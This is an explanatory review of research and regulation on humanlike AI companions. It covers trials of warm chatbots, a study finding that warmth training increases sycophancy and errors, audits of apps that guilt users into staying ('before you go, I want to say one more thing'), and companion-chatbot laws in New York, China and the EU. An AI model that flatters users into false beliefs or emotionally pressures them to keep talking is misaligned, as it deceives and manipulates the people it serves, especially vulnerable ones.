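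The trial also tested memory, a feature on Akbulut and colleagues' list, separately from humanlike style. Participants noticed when the model remembered them, but memory had no effect on how engaging they found it or on their health. It made them see the model as more of a friend by 3 points, compared with 14 for a relationship-seeking style. Among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model felt that it was more personalised to them. Memory might matter more over years than over four weeks.

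Conversations were of similar length in every group, so time spent is unlikely to explain the difference in attachment. The study compared warm models with deliberately cold ones, so replacing an ordinary assistant with a warm one would probably have a smaller effect. The participants were members of the general public, and an average effect of zero could hide harm to a few vulnerable people.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

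Their paper's first version, from March 2025, reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. That comparison was weak because the voices also changed how long people stayed. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. The revised version reports that no assigned condition, including the expressive voice, had a significant effect within a month on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

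Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all these measures, whichever version they had. This is the trial's most cited result, but the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so it is unclear whether heavy use made people lonelier or people who were becoming lonelier used the chatbot more. The same doubt applies to *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being.

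A trial that compares a companion with no companion avoids this problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises one that Guingrich and Graziano ran in 2025. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. But people who wanted social connection saw the companion as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. This fits the theory that lonely people respond most strongly, but it is a correlation within the group that used the companion.

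Other studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness. Fang and colleagues cite several in which even brief use did so, and *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by De Freitas and colleagues, "AI Companions Reduce Loneliness". These results need not conflict with the month-long trials, because a conversation can comfort someone that evening without leaving them less lonely a month later. Similarly, the lift in mood in Kirk and colleagues' trial did not lead to better health.

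### Warmth, flattery and wrong answers

None of these trials separates humanlike style from flattery. AnthroBench counts validation as a humanlike behaviour, and a relationship-seeking model may also agree with its user more often. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, investigated the connection in the models themselves. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong.

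Researchers took real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and trained five models on them. They then gave the original and warm models factual and medical questions, and prompts testing whether they would repeat common falsehoods or promote conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average, though the paper's abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. Nearly all of the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

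The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 12 when the user expressed sadness. In the researchers' illustration, a sad user suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. The warm models also made more mistakes when the user had expressed no opinion, so flattery cannot explain the whole effect. But the researchers' definition of warmth included validating language, so they may have directly trained the models to show some of this agreement.

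Training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, which suggests that warmth caused the warm models' additional errors. In the study's earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), instructing a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training it to be. Developers might therefore lose less accuracy if they add warmth through instructions.

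The result adds a risk that the earlier catalogues had largely overlooked. Weidinger and colleagues worried that a humanlike manner would make people trust a system beyond its abilities. In these tests, the manner made the system less reliable, so even a user whose trust stayed the same would be trusting it too much. The researchers tested models, not people, so they could not tell how many users would believe the extra errors or act on them.

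## Limits on humanlike design itself, from 2023

Regulators acted against a humanlike chatbot before researchers had run most of these experiments. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, to stop using Italian users' personal data. Italy had no law on artificial companions, so the authority relied on data protection law, which only partly fitted its concerns.

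### Replika

Luka marketed Replika as a virtual friend that could improve users' emotional well-being. The Garante objected that by intervening in a user's mood, the app "may increase the risks" for people who were still developing or emotionally fragile, according to Inquirer Technology's *Italy bans US-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. The Garante's urgent order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), cited press reports of tests on the app. The authority suspected breaches of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, and later listed the articles concerned as 5 (principles of data processing), 6 (legal basis), 8 (children's consent), 9 (sensitive data such as health information) and 25 (data protection by design).

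On 10 April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. According to the European Data Protection Board's notice, *AI*, the Garante found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data as of 2 February 2023, the date of the order. It also found that Luka's privacy policy was inadequate and that the company did not check ages, although it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante's announcement of the fine, also titled *AI*, mentions a pending court challenge.

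None of these findings concerns affection or dependence. Luka could have corrected all three faults and still offered adults the same flirtatious companion.

Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in the same month as the order. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that users reacted with something like grief. Laestadius and colleagues had already described such attachments in *Too human and not human enough* (2022), an analysis of 582 posts about mental health from a Replika forum on Reddit. Some users depended on the app much as people depend on a partner, and felt that it had needs they had to look after. The posts came from people who chose to write about the app, so they cannot show how common this is. But they suggest that design restrictions may hurt the people most attached to the features being removed.

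### Companions that resist a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues studied a narrower behaviour, how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A regulator could ban emotional pressure at that point without banning warmth in general. A language model played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.AI at 26.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which was built for wellness, never did this.

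The audit cannot show whether the companies intended these clingy goodbyes, since a model could have learned them from its training text. Flourish's result suggests that a developer can avoid them.

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Those who received a neutral farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those who received "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. Needier replies, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?", had smaller effects but still kept people longer than the neutral farewell did.

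Participants knew that Jessie was software, so a disclosure would not have protected them. Curiosity and anger explained why they stayed, rather than enjoyment. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave and over 40% answered politely, much as Reeves and Nass would have predicted.

The experiment shows that a companion can delay a user's exit, but it provides little evidence of lasting harm. An extra minute and a half is not dependence, and a teasing goodbye gives people more to answer than a neutral one. In a later study, people who read the "one more thing" message were no more inclined to abandon the app or warn others about it than people who read a neutral reply. Companies may therefore face little commercial pressure to drop the most effective tactic.

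### The Character.AI lawsuits

Lawsuits over children's deaths put more pressure on legislators than experiments did. Character.AI lets people chat with characters that users create. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company in a federal court in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Garcia alleged that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship, and that the company had designed its product to make children dependent. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. Other families also sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado who had died by suicide.

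In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and others from Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No jury decided what part the chatbots' humanlike design had played compared with other causes.

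Legislators acted before there was any such finding. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's new restrictions, she spoke of "too many tragic incidents that should have been stopped" (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*).

### China's measures

China restricts what an AI companion may do to adults as well as children. Five government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. The rules cover services offered to the public in China that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering,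 work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. It is less clear how regulators would treat a work assistant that some people use for company.

A provider may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage their real relationships. It also may not emotionally manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must display reminders that the content comes from AI and, after every two consecutive hours of use, a notice of the time spent. A provider that detects a threat to someone's life, such as an intention to commit suicide, must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

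The measures also require providers to offer an easy way to leave, to stop promptly when a user asks, and not to obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. This would cover the "one more thing" message. A provider that plans to close a service must warn users in advance, which might reduce the kind of distress that Replika's users reported, but the duty does not apply when a provider removes only a single feature.

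The measures ban virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, even with parental consent. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other humanlike services. Providers must identify minors and move them to a restricted mode with time limits. Parents must be able to see summaries of use, block characters and limit spending.

The fines are small. A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum is 200,000 yuan, for violations that endanger life or health and have harmful consequences. An order to shut down the service is a greater threat to a company. Providers must also file a safety assessment before launch, and app stores must check for one before listing the app.

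### New York's list of unsafe features

New York chose a broad definition of the product and a detailed list of forbidden behaviour. Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) contains twelve "unsafe AI companion features":

| Clause | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| (a) | Suggests that it is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions |
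| (b) | Implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority |
| (c) | Presents personal opinions or makes emotional appeals |
| (d) | Flatters the user or behaves sycophantically |
| (e) | Raises the user's emotions without being asked |
| (f) | Uses health information or personal matters that the user shared over twelve hours ago or in an earlier session |
| (g) | Deceives minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature |
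| (h) | Simulates companionship or deceives minors in other ways that the Attorney General specifies by regulation |
| (i) | Promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse |
| (j) | Encourages secrecy, isolation or avoiding help |
| (k) | Puts engagement ahead of its safety guardrails |
| (l) | Produces or facilitates sexually explicit material |

The law applies to any generative AI system that converses in ordinary language and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes ChatGPT as well as Replika. The exemptions for customer service, research and technical assistance apply only if the system cannot discuss anything else, so a general assistant does not qualify for them. A separate exemption covers businesses' internal systems.

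A provider may offer the listed features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. It must withhold them from everyone in New York whose age it has not checked, so it cannot avoid the law by not knowing users' ages.

Clause (f) limits memory, which is one of a general assistant's most useful functions. A 16-year-old who mentions a nut allergy on Monday would have to mention it again before asking for a recipe on Tuesday. The evidence for this limit is weak, since memory did not affect adults' health in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial. The clause also has no safety exception, so read literally, it would prevent a chatbot from considering suicidal thoughts that a teenager described the day before.

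The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation, nearly as much as China's maximum fine. Other available remedies are damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law does not specify whether one conversation can contain several violations, and it gives families no express right to sue.

### Other American laws and the EU's ban on manipulation

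Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Ten add protections for minors, usually a duty to take "reasonable measures" against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards that prolong use. New York's earlier law was one of the two without these protections, so S9051B moves the state from the weaker end of the group to the stricter end.

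Washington prohibits a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, including adults. Connecticut's law, the closest to S9051B, forbids a provider from offering minors a companion if the provider could reasonably foresee that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Most other states require only reasonable precautions, as Tobey and colleagues point out.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It protects adults as well as children, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But the requirement of significant harm makes the ban hard to apply to an AI system's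 ordinary expressions of affection.

### One message under three laws

Suppose a user tells a companion app about her mother's illness. The following week, she types that she has to leave, and the app replies, "I missed you. Are you still sad about your mother? Don't go yet."

| Sentence | Article 50(1) | China's measures | S9051B, unless the provider has established that she is an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
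| "I missed you." | Lawful with notice | Lawful alone, but could form part of inducing dependence; banned from a minor's virtual partner or relative | Barred by (a), and probably by (b) |
| "Are you still sad about your mother?" | Lawful with notice | Generally lawful | Barred by (e) and (f) |
| "Don't go yet." | Lawful with notice | Barred, because it obstructs her exit | Probably barred by (c) as an emotional appeal |

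Article 50(1) requires only a clear notice, whatever the message contains. Article 5 might apply to a long campaign of such messages that caused serious harm, but it is unlikely to apply to this message alone. If she is 30 and has passed an age check, S9051B permits all three sentences, but China's exit rule still protects her. Which law protects her most therefore depends on her age.

### Objections and court challenges

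New York's clauses on opinions, emotions and flattery regulate what a chatbot expresses, so they could be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway declined at that stage to hold that it does, but left the question open.

Defenders of the law can cite recent decisions in favour of protecting minors. The Supreme Court accepted age checks for pornography sites in 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media in 2026. Masnick and Gellis, in *Netchoice stories*, criticise both rulings and see age checks spreading to other kinds of speech. But the pornography ruling gives S9051B limited support because it concerned material that states may lawfully keep from children, which does not include a chatbot saying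 "I missed you".

The law's vagueness is a more practical problem. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) reports that Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a chatbot praises the opening of a student's essay, the praise may be flattery or accurate feedback. The law defines neither flattery nor sycophancy, though the Attorney General can clarify both terms by regulation. Until then, cautious providers may remove helpful encouragement.

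Age checks also burden adults, who must prove their age, not just state it, before they can use a chatbot that remembers their personal problems. The law requires providers to offer more than one method, including one that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. Providers must also delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires them to keep it. These safeguards reduce the privacy risk, but some adults may still refuse the check and lose features the law was not meant to deny them.

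Some young people may lose a source of comfort. Clause (e) stops a chatbot from asking a withdrawn teenager how things are at home unless the teenager raises the subject. The loss may be modest, because warmth did not measurably improve adults' health in the month-long trials, but nobody has run a comparable trial with isolated teenagers.

Nobody appears to have challenged S9051B in court by early December 2026, but technology companies are challenging similar laws. NetChoice, their trade association, sued New York in November over state-written warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) presents the warnings as compelled speech, an argument that could also threaten chatbot notices. Google, Meta and TikTok are challenging California's ban on "psychologically exploitative" social media features for children under 16, according to *Social media giants sue California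 to overturn law shielding kids* (Smalley, 2026).

Another NetChoice suit could affect S9051B more directly. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026) describes the group's challenge to rules under the SAFE for Kids Act, from which S9051B borrows its methods of checking age. Even if NetChoice wins, chatbot providers might still have to check ages, because S9051B contains its own default standard for periods when no such rules are in effect.

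Companies that want to stop the law before January have little time to sue. In September 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, mainly because Elon Musk's xAI had waited three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

Congress could override the state laws, but Levy reported in October that it was doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has warned states against regulating AI, and in a December 2025 executive order he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Trump also asked officials to draft a federal override, but the order exempted child-safety rules from it. That exemption might spare S9051B while still allowing protections for adults to be overridden.

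### A list of features or a duty of care

A general duty of care would require providers to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, without listing each forbidden behaviour. One argument for it comes from the farewell experiment, in which the message "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people talking longer than any other. The message expresses no feeling, claims no relationship and contains no flattery, so it may escape all twelve of New York's clauses unless the Attorney General adds it under clause (h). Under a duty of care, a provider that knew the message prolonged conversations would have to consider whether this harmed users.

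A California law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. This approach can adapt to new products and still allow harmless warmth. But providers are less certain what it requires, and auditors must judge foreseeable harm even though experiments have not established which humanlike features cause it.

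Some states are already asking courts to make similar judgements under ordinary consumer protection law. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The attorneys general accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults, and no court has yet ruled on those claims. Three of the eight states, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, also have companion laws that take effect in 2027. Those laws cover any chatbot that simulates human conversation, so ChatGPT may soon have to satisfy both kinds of rules there.
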